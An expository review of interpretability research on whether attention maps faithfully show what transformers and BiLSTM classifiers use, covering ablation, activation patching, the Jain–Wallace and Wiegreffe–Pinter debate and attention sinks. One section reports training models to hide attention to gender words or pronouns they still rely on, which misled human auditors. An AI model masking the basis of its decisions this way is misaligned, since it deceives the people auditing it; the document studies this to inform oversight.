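# Whether attention weights show what a transformer uses, carries or needs

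## What attention computes and what a map could show

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models, uses attention to move information from one part of its input to another. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. For each input, the network computes tables of attention weights. Each weight is a number between 0 and 1, the share of attention that one position in the input gives to another. An attention map is a picture of such a table. Maps are easy to produce and look at, and people often treat them as explanations of a model's answers. How much a map can explain depends on what the weights multiply and what the rest of the network does with the product.

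### From tokens to weights

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. A vector had 512 entries in the base model of Vaswani and colleagues and can have tens of thousands in large models. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The attention part moves information between positions, and the feed-forward part transforms the vector at each position separately. Each part adds its output to the existing vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector at the last position into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the model turns these scores into probabilities for the next token.

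The attention part of a layer consists of several heads that work in parallel, eight of them in the original design. Every head has its own query, key, value and output matrices, written $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$, whose entries come from training. Let $x_i$ be the residual-stream vector at position $i$. To compute how much position $i$ reads from position $j$, the head multiplies $x_i$ by $W_Q$, which gives a query vector, and $x_j$ by $W_K$, which gives a key vector. The dot product of the two, divided by the square root of their number of entries $d_k$, is the score $s_{ij}$. The softmax function then exponentiates the scores and divides each by their total, which gives the attention weight $a_{ij}$:

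$$s_{ij} = \frac{(x_i W_Q)\cdot(x_j W_K)}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m} e^{s_{im}}}$$

Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the scores from growing too large as $d_k$ increases. If the entries of the query and key were independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product would have variance $d_k$, and large scores make the softmax's gradients almost vanish. Models that generate text from left to right also apply a mask, which replaces the score of every later position with minus infinity. Since the exponential of minus infinity is 0, each position can read only from itself and earlier positions.

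The softmax depends only on the differences between scores. With two positions, a difference of about 2.2 gives weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and adding 10 to both scores doesn't change the weights. Because the weights at each position sum to 1, a head must assign all of its weight even when there is nothing useful to read. In many models, much of that weight goes to the first token.

### What a head writes

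The weights are half of the computation. The head also multiplies each $x_j$ by $W_V$, which gives a value vector, adds up the value vectors in proportion to their attention weights, and multiplies the sum by $W_O$ before adding it to the residual stream. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the result in one line:

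$$\text{output}_i = \sum_{j} a_{ij}\; x_j W_V W_O = \sum_{j} a_{ij}\; x_j W_{OV}$$

The product $W_{OV}$ is the OV map. (The formulas leave out layer normalisation, a rescaling that most models apply before each part of a layer.) Vaswani and colleagues described the same step as joining the results of all heads end to end and multiplying them by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to giving each head its own block of the matrix and adding up the outputs, so researchers can study each head by itself.

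In this form, the query and key matrices enter only through $a_{ij}$, which fixes where the head reads. The value and output matrices enter only through $W_{OV}$, which fixes what the head writes once it reads there. Elhage and colleagues call these two functions "completely separable" and illustrate this with a thought experiment on a model with one attention layer and no feed-forward part. If we store the attention weights from one run and hold them fixed in a second, the output scores become a linear function of the input tokens, because the softmax was the only nonlinear step between them.

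The separation also produces a characteristic error in such small models. Suppose one head helps to complete both "keep ... in mind" and "keep ... at bay". The words "in" and "at" both attend to "keep", and the OV map turns "keep" into higher scores for "mind" and "bay". But the OV map receives only "keep", not the word attending to it, so the head must also raise the scores for "keep ... in bay" and "keep ... at mind". A map of this head would show a strong link from "in" to "keep", but not which continuations the head makes more likely.

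In a deeper model, the split still holds within each head, but the head's inputs are more complicated. Earlier heads have written to the residual stream, and their output can change the queries, keys and values of later heads. The vector at position $j$ may therefore contain information from several other positions, even though the map still labels that position with its original token.

### One map, several contributions

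A head's direct contribution to an answer's logit follows from the same formula with one more factor, the column of the final matrix that belongs to that answer. Multiplying $x_j W_{OV}$ by this column gives the amount that position $j$ would add to the logit if the head gave that position all its weight. Multiplying again by $a_{ij}$ gives the amount it actually adds. The direct contribution counts only what the head sends straight to the output and leaves out anything that later layers do with it.

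Suppose a head reads from two tokens, with weight 0.9 on the first and 0.1 on the second. If the first token's value would add 2 points to the answer's score at full weight, it contributes 0.9 × 2 = +1.8. Changing the OV map but not the query and key matrices leaves the attention map the same. However, the first token's value could now subtract 2 points at full weight, contributing −1.8, or have no effect on the score, contributing 0. The same weight of 0.9 can therefore belong to a head that supports the answer, works against it, or has no direct effect on it.

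The second token can also matter, despite its weight of 0.1. If its value would add 20 points at full weight, it contributes +2.0, more than a first token that contributes +1.8. Ferrando and colleagues note that attention weights alone do not reflect the magnitude of the vectors they multiply, and describe alternatives that measure the length of the weighted value vector. Length would reveal a large vector with a small weight, but it would not distinguish +1.8 from −1.8, because a vector and its negative are equally long.

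### Four claims and their tests

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a good model completes with "Rome". If an attention head's map for this prompt shows a strong link from the last position back to "Colosseum", a reader may conclude that the last position read from "Colosseum", that it picked up the landmark's identity there, that the head converted this identity into a higher score for "Rome", and that the model could not have answered "Rome" without the link. These are claims about routing, information content, transformation and causal necessity, respectively. They need different evidence, and a map bears directly only on routing.

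An attention map shows routing for only one head in one layer. Information can move from "Colosseum" to "is" in an early layer and from "is" to the last position in a later one, and neither map would show a link between "Colosseum" and the last position. Averaging maps over heads can also hide a sharp pattern in a single head. To establish a route that spans several layers, a researcher has to trace it through those layers and intervene on the connections along it.

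To find out what information a head carries, researchers usually train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property, such as the country a landmark is in, from a vector inside the model. Here they need to probe the vector that the head moves, because much of the information at a position may never enter the head's output. In the original transformer, the value matrix reduces 512 numbers to 64. A probe may also learn the task itself instead of finding the answer in the vector, so researchers compare it with a second probe trained on randomly assigned labels. When a probe succeeds, the property can be recovered from the vector, but Ferrando and colleagues stress that this is a correlation and gives no evidence that the model uses the property for its prediction.

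Testing a claim about transformation requires examining the OV map. In a one-layer model, Elhage and colleagues multiply this map out into a table covering every pair of tokens in the vocabulary. Each entry gives how much reading one token raises or lowers the score of an output token. With a vocabulary of 50,000, the table has 2.5 billion entries, so they look for ways to summarize it. For example, a head that copies should raise the score of whatever token it reads, which tends to give the table positive eigenvalues. They regard this as strong evidence of copying but not proof, since a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still lower some tokens' own scores. In larger models, feed-forward layers and later heads process the head's output further, but the table describes only the head's direct effect on the final scores.

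Showing that a model needs a part of its computation or input requires an intervention. In an ablation, a researcher removes or replaces that part, runs the rest of the model, and measures how the output changes. The part may be an attention head, a single link between two positions, or a word in the prompt. The replacement may be zero, an average over many inputs, or the value from a different input. This choice affects the result, because a model can fail simply because it receives values that did not occur in training.

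Replacing a value with one from another input, a method called activation patching, can also test for a specific kind of information. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend it over plain ablation in most situations. If the replacement comes from "The Louvre is in", the two runs differ in almost nothing but the landmark, so a change in the output points to parts that deal with the landmark. If it comes from an Italian translation of the original sentence, the language changes and the landmark stays the same. Ablating with zeros removes everything the part carried, so it can't show whether the landmark or the language mattered.

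### Necessity, sufficiency and size

A head can contribute to an answer without being necessary for it. Suppose that the answer leads its nearest rival by 5 points, a gap that researchers call the logit difference. Suppose also that the head that adds +1.8 to the answer's score does not affect the rival's score, and that later layers do not react to its removal. Removing the head then reduces the lead to 3.2, and the model still chooses the same answer. If the lead had been 1 point, removing the head would have put the rival ahead by 0.8. The head and its map are the same in both cases, and only what the rest of the model adds is different.

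In a study that counts changed answers, the head would appear unnecessary when the lead is 5 and decisive when it is 1. Probabilities also distort the comparison. If the two answers were the only candidates, losing 1.8 points would lower the preferred answer's probability from 99.3 to 96.1 per cent with the larger lead, and from 73 to 31 per cent with the smaller. Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most, because heads add to the residual stream and the logit difference is roughly linear in that sum. They also warn that a patch that merely damages the model may raise the logit difference by lowering the wrong answer's score, and so look like an improvement.

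Necessity and sufficiency require different experiments. To test whether a part is necessary, a researcher corrupts it in a normal run. To test whether it is sufficient, the researcher takes a corrupted run, in which the model no longer gives the answer, and restores the part to its state in the normal run. Heimersheim and Nanda use two logic gates to show that these tests can give different results. If a component C produces the right output only when both A and B work, corrupting either one breaks the output, so each is necessary, but restoring A alone in a corrupted run doesn't help while B is still broken. If C needs only one of the two, restoring either is enough, and corrupting one does no harm while the other still works.

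Heads that can stand in for one another resemble the second gate and make a negative result hard to interpret. If an ablation leaves the answer unchanged, the part may have contributed nothing. It may also have contributed a lot, but another part made up for the loss or the answer's lead was too large for the loss to change it. The direct contribution of +1.8 and the effect of an ablation can therefore disagree even when both are correct. Ferrando and colleagues distinguish a head's direct effect, along the path straight to the output, from its total effect, which also includes how later components respond to the change.

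The more convincing studies combine several interventions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, sets three conditions for strong evidence of a proposed mechanism: restoring the mechanism brings the behaviour back, ablating it destroys the behaviour, and the effect holds on examples outside the original set. A real mechanism can fail the ablation test if other parts of the model can produce the same behaviour, so the standard is better for confirming a mechanism than for ruling one out.

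### How maps came to serve as explanations

The practice of inspecting attention weights is older than the transformer. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (2014) added attention to a translation network that processed text one word at a time, and presented plots of the weights as "an intuitive way to inspect" how the words of the two languages lined up. For the French phrase "zone économique européenne", the weights link "zone" to "Area" in "European Economic Area", then "économique" to "Economic" and "européenne" to "European", which anyone who knows both languages can see is right. Vaswani and colleagues suggested that their design might also make models more interpretable, and noted that many heads seemed to follow the syntax and meaning of sentences.

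*Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019) explains that because attention calculates a distribution over the inputs, earlier researchers had used that distribution to interpret model decisions. The word "attention" probably encouraged this too. A 2021 review, *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, begins its account of the method by remarking that human readers attend only to the key part of a text. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, add that the maps seemed transparent beside the opaque internal states of earlier networks. They also observe that researchers rarely stated the underlying assumption, that a token with a high weight must matter to the decision. Researchers tested this assumption directly in 2019, in a dispute over text classifiers.

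In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausible explanations, which people find convincing, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its output. The weights in the French example are plausible because they match what a bilingual reader would have done. To show why plausibility is poor evidence of faithfulness, Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the better-looking explanations and would make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with the model's reasoning. Mistaking plausibility for faithfulness is most dangerous when people act on the explanation itself, as when a judge relies on a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend.

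On this view, a heat map over the input, such as an attention map, is a claim about which parts mattered, and it can be tested by erasure. Deleting the words the map ranks highest should change the decision, and deleting those it ranks lowest should not. Jacovi and Goldberg note that such maps rest on the assumption, which they do not endorse, that parts of the input contribute independently. The two logic gates violate this assumption because the effect of A depends on the state of B, and a map with one number for each position cannot record that dependence.

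They also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation simpler than the model loses information, so a critic will always find some input on which it fails. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or type of input. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) still adopts this graded view, and adds that any check of an explanation must be one the explanation could fail.

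## Text classifiers that keep their answers under different attention

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, asked whether the words with the highest attention weights are responsible for a classifier's answer. Their classifiers were simpler than a transformer. Each had a single attention layer with one set of weights, and the final layer received all its information about the text through that layer. They found that the weights agreed poorly with other measures of importance, and that very different weights often produced the same answer. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the poor agreement but disputed what the alternative weights prove.

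### One attention layer over a recurrent network

Jain and Wallace worked mainly with a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text word by word in both directions. At each word $t$ it produces a vector $h_t$, the hidden state, which can hold information from anywhere in the text. The attention layer gives each hidden state a weight $\alpha_t$ and adds up the states in proportion to these weights. A final layer with parameters $\theta$ turns the sum into a score, and the function $\sigma$ turns the score into a probability:

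$$\hat{y} = \sigma\Big(\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Big)$$

An attention map for this model highlights words, but the weights apply to the hidden states. For comparison, Jain and Wallace trained a simpler network, the averaging encoder. It processes each word separately before the attention layer, so the state at one word contains no information about the others.

In most of the tasks, the models chose between two labels. They classified film reviews as positive or negative (in the IMDb collection and the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, or SST), AG News stories as business or world affairs, and newsgroup posts as hockey or baseball. Two tasks used hospital discharge summaries. In Diabetes, the models identified patients with a diabetes code in their records, and in Anemia they distinguished chronic from acute cases. The average text length ranged from 19 words in SST to more than 2,000 in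 Anemia. Jain and Wallace also tested question answering and natural language inference, in which models predict whether one sentence follows from another.

### Comparing the weights with other measures of importance

If attention weights explain an answer, they should roughly agree with other measures of how much each word matters. Jain and Wallace used gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to a small change in a word's input while the attention weights stay fixed. They also used leave-one-out effects, the change in output after deleting a word and running the model again. They ranked the words of each text by attention weight and by each of these measures, then compared the rankings using Kendall's τ. This is the share of word pairs that two rankings order alike minus the share they order differently. It is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

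On IMDb, the average correlation between the BiLSTM's attention weights and the gradients was 0.37. This means the two rankings put just over 68 per cent of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50 per cent for unrelated rankings. The weights' correlation with leave-one-out effects was 0.30 to 0.31. The newsgroup posts gave the lowest values, with gradient correlations of 0.08 for baseball and 0.13 for hockey. The averaging encoder's correlations were much higher, at 0.65 to 0.66 on IMDb and 0.81 on Anemia, where the BiLSTM's were 0.42 to 0.43.

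The formula explains much of this gap. In the averaging encoder, word $t$ affects the output only through $h_t$, so its gradient contains $\alpha_t$ as a factor and tends to be large when the weight is high. In the BiLSTM, the same word affects many hidden states, so its gradient depends on the weights of all those states, while the map shows only $\alpha_t$.

Kendall's τ counts every pair of words, including the many pairs in a long review that hardly matter, and Jain and Wallace acknowledge that this noise may lower the correlations. They reply that it should also lower the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out effects, but these two measures agreed with each other better than leave-one-out effects agreed with the weights, by more than 0.2 on average, except on the inference task. The noise should also have lowered the correlations for the averaging encoder. The weights may still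 be right about the few most important words and wrong only about the rest. Jain and Wallace also do not treat gradients or leave-one-out effects as the truth about importance, and they admit that there is no set standard for how high the correlation should be.

Wiegreffe and Pinter found this part of the work convincing and directed their criticism at the experiments with alternative weights.

### Shuffled weights and distant weights

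In the first of these experiments, Jain and Wallace kept each text's hidden states fixed, randomly shuffled its attention weights among the words 100 times, and recorded the median change in the output. For many texts the output hardly changed, even when one word had received a large share of the attention. For example, the BiLSTM gave one scathing film review a 0.01 probability of being positive, and its attention map highlighted the word "waste". Shuffling the weights changed that probability by a median of only 0.006.

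Jain and Wallace then used an optimiser to find, for each text, attention weights as different as possible from the original ones while changing the output by at most 0.01, or 0.05 in question answering, where there are more possible answers. They measured the difference by the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets of weights and about 0.69 for sets that put their weight on entirely different words. The search often came close to this maximum. In the scathing review, it moved the attention from "waste" to "was", and the probability stayed at 0.01. Jain and Wallace argue that the two words cannot both be responsible for the verdict, so highlighting either one is misleading.

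Diabetes was the main exception. When the model classified a patient as diabetic, changing the attention weights changed the output considerably, and very different weights that gave the same output were hard to find, though they were easy to find when it classified the patient as not diabetic. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words in a patient's summary indicate diabetes almost with certainty, so the model has to use those words to make the diagnosis.

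Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, rewrite the classifier's score in a way that accounts for both the rule and the exception. Leaving out a constant, the score is

$$\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t = \sum_t \alpha_t\,(\theta \cdot h_t)$$

The term $\theta \cdot h_t$ is the score the model would give if position $t$ had all the attention. Since the weights sum to 1, the actual score is a weighted average of these scores. Suppose every position in a favourable review scores between 3.9 and 4.1. Any set of weights then gives a score in that range and a probability between 0.980 and 0.984, so neither the shuffling nor the search can change the answer much.

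Trained BiLSTMs can come close to this case. In an SST example, Tutek and Šnajder found that most positions alone gave nearly the same probability as the whole sentence. The recurrent layers had already spread information about the sentence's sentiment across the positions before the attention layer combined them.

Suppose instead that one position in a diabetic patient's record scores +10 and all others score −4. With a weight of 0.9 on the +10 position and the rest spread over the others, the total is 8.6, and the model confidently answers yes. If shuffling moves the 0.9 to an ordinary word, the total falls to −2.6 or lower, and the answer becomes no. For a patient without diabetes, every position scores about −4, so the answer is no whatever the weights are. Tutek and Šnajder scored their models by F1, which combines the share of positive answers that are right with the share of true cases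 found. On Diabetes, every change they made to the weights reduced F1 to 0.

### What alternative weights prove

Wiegreffe and Pinter object that a trained component computes attention weights from the hidden states, so the weights are not free parameters. Training has adjusted this component and the rest of the network to each other, but Jain and Wallace disconnected the component and chose new weights for each text separately. They therefore did not show that any single model would produce the misleading maps, and nobody would have been shown such a map as an explanation. Jain and Wallace concede that the attention component might assign low likelihood to their alternative weights.

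Wiegreffe and Pinter also object that attention offers an explanation, not the only one, so finding another does not make the first wrong. An IMDb review has 179 words on average, and a yes-or-no classifier reduces the states at all of them to one number. Many combinations of attention weights can produce the same number, so it is unsurprising that an optimiser finds one. Jain and Wallace had anticipated this objection too, but would prefer a model to highlight every plausible explanation when there are several.

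These replies bear more on whether the new maps are rival explanations than on whether the answer needed the old weights. Changing the weights by hand tests that need, as the ablations described earlier do. A model can fail under such a test because it receives unfamiliar values, but this isn't a concern when its answer stays the same. The experiments are therefore good evidence that many answers did not depend on where the attention went, though they do not show that the original map was wrong about which hidden states the model read.

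### Whether the task needs attention at all

Wiegreffe and Pinter also questioned the choice of tasks. They argued that if a classifier works as well without learned attention, there is little point in asking whether its attention explains anything. They compared the ordinary BiLSTM with a version that gave every hidden state the same weight. F1 fell from 0.964 to 0.960 on AG News and from 0.942 to 0.934 on the newsgroup posts. They dropped both tasks from their later experiments but kept SST as a borderline case, where F1 fell from 0.831 to 0.822. F1 fell more on IMDb (0.902 to 0.879), Anemia (0.938 to 0.899) and Diabetes (0.775 to 0.706).

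However, a model trained with learned attention may rely on its weights, even if a model trained with uniform attention can learn to do without them. Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) measured both effects in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*. On IMDb, training and testing with uniform weights lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, while imposing uniform weights on a model already trained with attention lowered it by 6.3 points. On Yelp reviews, the drops were 0.5 and 6.3 points. So a task may hardly need attention even though a model trained on it makes some use of its weights.

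Vashishth and colleagues argue that the negative results are specific to tasks with a single text. In those tasks, the weight of each hidden state comes from comparing it with a fixed learned vector, so attention works like a gate that lets some states through more than others. With a second text, the weights also depend on that text. On the inference task, using uniform weights in both training and testing lowered accuracy by 41.8 points, and shuffling the learned weights lowered it by 41.0. In translation from English to German, imposing uniform weights on a trained model lowered its BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, from 31.3 to 1.9.

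They conclude that attention reflects the model's reasoning in such tasks. But in their inference model, the final layer receives only a weighted sum of the first sentence's hidden states, and the second sentence can influence the answer only through the weights. Making the weights uniform therefore hides the second sentence from the classifier. Accuracy fell from 75.7 to 33.9 per cent, about chance level for three labels. This shows that the attention layer was necessary, but not that the words with the highest weights decided the answer.

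### Adversaries trained as whole models

To meet their own objection, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained complete models to produce misleading maps. They began with an ordinary model and trained a second one to match its outputs on every text while keeping its attention weights far from the original's. The second model minimised

$$\text{difference in outputs} \;-\; \lambda \times \text{difference in attention}$$

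where a larger $\lambda$ rewards more distant attention. Unlike the optimiser that treated each text separately, this model had to find one set of parameters for all of them.

Text classifiers can be trained to give similar outputs with different attention, but at a given distance in attention, they reproduced the ordinary model's outputs less accurately than the weights found by Jain and Wallace's search did. In a review that praises "brilliant and moving performances", the search put all the weight on one arbitrary word, while the trained adversary gave several words more than 0.1 each. Changing the attention without lowering F1 was harder on some tasks than on others. With $\lambda$ at 0.001, the IMDb adversary reached a divergence of 0.615, close to the maximum, with an F1 of 0.905 against 0.902 for the ordinary model. On Diabetes, the same setting reached a divergence of 0.646, but F1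 fell from 0.775 to 0.690.

Attention weights can differ between models even without an adversary. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight ordinary models from different random seeds and compared their attention weights. On SST, the weights were surprisingly similar across seeds. For patients without diabetes, they already varied widely, so an adversary's distant weights are less impressive there. This variation is consistent with every position leading to the same "no" answer, since training would then do little to favor any of them.

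They also tested whether the weights contain useful information about words. They trained a small network, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), that processes each word without access to its neighbours and combines the words using fixed weights taken from another model. The BiLSTM's weights should help the MLP if they mark informative words, and an adversary's weights should help it just as much if they are an equally good explanation. The results below use the adversaries trained with $\lambda = 0.001$.

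| Task | BiLSTM, learned attention | BiLSTM, uniform attention | MLP, uniform weights | MLP, BiLSTM's weights | MLP, adversary's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |

The BiLSTM's weights gave the MLP a higher F1 on all four tasks than either uniform weights or weights the MLP learned itself (which scored 0.699 on Diabetes and 0.888 on IMDb). Adversarial weights did much worse on Diabetes, IMDb and SST, but on Anemia they did as well as the original ones, at 0.932 against 0.931. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute this to the Anemia data, which contain many positive cases, each likely to have a few indicative words. These words were hard to avoid in adversarial training, and the resulting weights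 stayed closer to the original ones, with a divergence of about 0.58, compared with more than 0.61 on the other tasks.

"Attention is not not Explanation" concludes that ordinary training teaches the attention layer something meaningful about which words matter, and that an adversary cannot easily imitate it. The evidence supports this for the relation between words and labels. It is weaker evidence that attention is faithful, meaning that it shows which words the BiLSTM used. The MLP tests whether the highlighted words predict the label, but the BiLSTM may have used other words that predict it equally well.

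The IMDb adversary also gives some support to the other side. As a complete model it classified reviews as well as the original, but the MLP scored an F1 of only 0.700 with its weights, compared with about 0.67 for calling every review positive. Its attention therefore highlighted words with little information about the classification. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that such models should concern anyone looking for the one faithful explanation. But they think neither side's results rule out attention for people who want only a plausible explanation.

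### Removing what the model attends to

The map could also fail for a simpler reason, if the weights don't match the importance of the hidden states themselves. Serrano and Smith tested this in *Is Attention Interpretable?* with classifiers that chose among five or ten categories. They set selected weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and ran the final layer again. Their test sets a lower standard than Jain and Wallace's because it doesn't check whether a hidden state still represents the word at its position.

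Removing the state with the highest weight usually changed the output more than removing a random one. When it didn't, the two weights tended to be close. But even when the highest weight exceeded the random state's weight by 0.4, the two removals often had almost the same effect. With a recurrent network that attended to sentences, neither removal changed the chosen category in 84.2 to 89.6 per cent of test texts, depending on the dataset. Serrano and Smith point out that a question about sports may contain several sentences that are each enough to identify its topic.

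To get around such redundancy, they removed states one after another, starting with the highest weight, until the category changed. If the weights rank importance well, few removals should be needed. They compared this order with a random one, the order given by the gradient of the output with respect to each weight, and the order given by the product of gradient and weight. Attention often needed fewer removals than the random order. But in every model with a recurrent or convolutional encoder, the texts on which the gradient order needed fewer removals than attention outnumbered those on which it needed more by at least 1.6 to 1.

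It makes sense that gradients worked well, because the gradient for a weight depends on the contents of the hidden state, which the weight alone leaves out. Multiplying the gradient by the weight approximates the position's contribution, and ranking by this product often required slightly fewer removals than ranking by the gradient alone.

None of the rankings gave short explanations for the recurrent models. When these models attended to all the words of a text at once, changing the category often required removing a large fraction of the positions. Models with convolutional encoders, in which a state receives information only from nearby words, required fewer removals. With no encoder, the number dropped sharply, and attention ranked positions about as well as gradients did, or better. Serrano and Smith conclude that the recurrent layers had spread the relevant signal over many positions.

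Tutek and Šnajder tried to prevent this through training. They either penalised the distance between each hidden state and the vector of the word at its position, which they call tying, or also trained the BiLSTM to predict masked words. On IMDb, shuffling the attention weights reduced F1 by 13.4 points for the ordinary model and by 43.3 for the tied model, whose F1 before shuffling was only 1.2 points lower. The tied model's answers therefore depended much more on where its attention went. This dependence is necessary for the weights to show faithfully what the model uses, but not sufficient. Tutek and Šnajder want datasets in which people have marked the relevant words, though agreement with those marks would mainly measure plausibility.

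### Models trained to hide their attention

A developer could also produce a reassuring map on purpose. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, chose words that a model needed for its task and penalised attention to them during training. If $A$ is the total weight on these words, the penalty is

$$R = -\lambda \log(1 - A)$$

It is 0 when the model gives them no attention and grows without limit as $A$ approaches 1. The model really computes the resulting maps, so the objection that nobody would ever see them does not apply.

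One task was to distinguish surgeons from other physicians by their biographies, using data the researchers had skewed so that gender helped predict the answer. An ordinary BiLSTM gave gender words 50.3 per cent of its attention and reached 96.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 93.3 per cent for a model without access to those words. When training penalised attention to gender words, that attention fell below 0.01 per cent and accuracy was 96.7 per cent. In a constructed task where pronouns determined the label, the BiLSTM trained with the penalty remained at 100 per cent accuracy with almost no attention on the pronouns, while models without access to them reached only about 63 per cent.

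Pruthi and colleagues then set the weights on the pronouns to exactly zero. The manipulated BiLSTM still classified more than 99 per cent of biographies correctly, because it had copied information from the pronouns into the hidden states of neighbouring words. The accuracy of a model with attention directly over separate word vectors fell to about 50 per cent, because it could not copy information between words. Before the weights were set to zero, this model had still used the pronouns despite their small weights, because training had made their vectors much longer.

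The manipulation sometimes lowered accuracy. In a sentiment task where the model had to ignore an added sentence from Wikipedia, it reduced the BiLSTM's attention to the film review, but accuracy also fell from 76.9 to 61.0 per cent. Pruthi and colleagues suspect that this model was too small to learn to ignore the added sentence and attend less to the review at the same time.

Three graduate students looked at attention maps from the surgeon classifiers and judged whether gender had influenced each prediction. They said it had for 66 per cent of the ordinary model's predictions and none of the manipulated model's, although both models relied on gender. They rated the trustworthiness of the manipulated maps at 2.67 on a scale from 1 to 4, close to the 3.00 they gave the original maps. Adversarial maps made with Wiegreffe and Pinter's method scored 1.00, because they usually concentrated on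 a single uninformative word. The sample is small, but the result illustrates why an auditor cannot rely on an attention map without knowing what the developer trained the model to do.

### From recurrent networks to transformers

Jain and Wallace limited their doubts to recurrent models, and the comparisons of encoders support that limit for the weak correlations and the late changes of category. When the hidden states held less information from other words, the correlations were stronger and the category changed earlier. A transformer has no recurrent layers, but its attention layers also mix information from different positions, so the same doubt applies to the attention maps of its later layers.

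Keeping each word's vector in the hidden state did not force a recurrent classifier to use it. When Tutek and Šnajder joined the two vectors end to end, shuffling the attention weights lowered F1 on IMDb by 14.0 points, compared with 13.4 without the word's vector. They report comparable results from adding the vectors, which is similar to how a transformer's residual stream adds each layer's output to the existing vector instead of replacing it. The residual stream therefore may not make a transformer depend on its attention weights either. In a preliminary test with more recurrent layers, the ordinary model became even less sensitive to its weights. With three layers, shuffling lowered its F1 on IMDb by only 1.4 points.

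The experiments with alternative weights apply less directly to transformers, where changing the weights in one layer also changes the inputs to the next. When Vashishth and colleagues shuffled the weights in BERT, a transformer that reads a whole text at once, performance fell substantially even on single-text classification. They attribute this to BERT computing weights for every word in relation to every other, so that attention is no longer a simple gate. The drop may also come partly from giving later layers vectors unlike those they received in training.

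In *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022) replaced each head's attention weights with that head's average over many texts in three related transformers, BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. The weights no longer depended on the text, but information still moved between positions. They left the rest of the transformer unchanged and trained a small classifier on its output. Performance over six tasks fell by 8 per cent on average. Replacing the weights in only half of the heads usually reduced performance little or not at all.

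With averaged attention weights in place of text-specific ones, the smaller RoBERTa's accuracy on SST fell only from 0.91 to 0.87, but its score for judging whether sentences are grammatical fell from 0.47 to 0.31. Models that performed better to begin with lost more. Whether the answer needs text-specific weights depends on the task and the model, as it did with uniform attention in the BiLSTM. Hassid and colleagues found that most heads attended largely to the same or neighbouring positions whatever the text, a pattern that averaged weights can reproduce.

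Pruthi and colleagues showed more clearly that attention maps can be deceptive in transformers when they applied their penalty to BERT in the sentiment task with the added sentence. BERT collects information for classification at a special position at the start of the text, and they penalised this position's attention to the review. They also blocked attention between the review and the added sentence, so the model could not move the evidence to unpenalised words as the BiLSTM had. The largest share of attention that any head gave to the review fell from 96.2 to about 0.001 per cent, while accuracy fell from 90.8 to 90.2 per cent. Accuracy without the review was about 50 per cent, so the evidence must still have reached the special position through links with tiny weights.

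Evidence from models that generate text is more recent. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) observes that the studies in this dispute mostly used encoder models and classification. *ICE* (2026) tests language models by removing words from their input. It computes a win rate for attention as an explanation and treats 50 to 55 per cent as near-random. For Llama 3.2 on an inference task, attention's win rate was 86.4 per cent when the test deleted the words, but 42.6 per cent when it replaced them with retrieved text. For Qwen on the same task, the two methods gave similar rates, 77.3 and 77.5 per cent. An attention-based explanation can therefore pass or fail depending on what replaces the missing words, and the choice of replacement affects other ablations too. *ICE* also found almost no correlation (0.016 to 0.033) between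 the plausibility of attention-based explanations and their faithfulness in the three language models it compared.

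## The first token and the attention it draws

In current language models, later positions usually give much of their attention weight to the first token, whether it is a word, a line break or a marker with no meaning of its own. This appears as a bright column in the attention map, and researchers call such a position an attention sink. Ranking tokens by attention, as the classifier studies ranked words, would put the first token at the top for almost any text.

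### How common sinks are

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, introduced the term "attention sink" in work on language models. They averaged the attention scores of Llama-2-7B over 256 short sentences. In the two lowest layers, positions attended mostly to recent tokens, but in the layers above, all heads attended heavily to the first token. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, survey more than 200 studies and cite a finding that the first token often receives the highest weight in 98 per cent of heads in Llama and similar models. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, report that the first token's average weight was 0.63 in a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and 0.71 in models with 3 and 8 billion.

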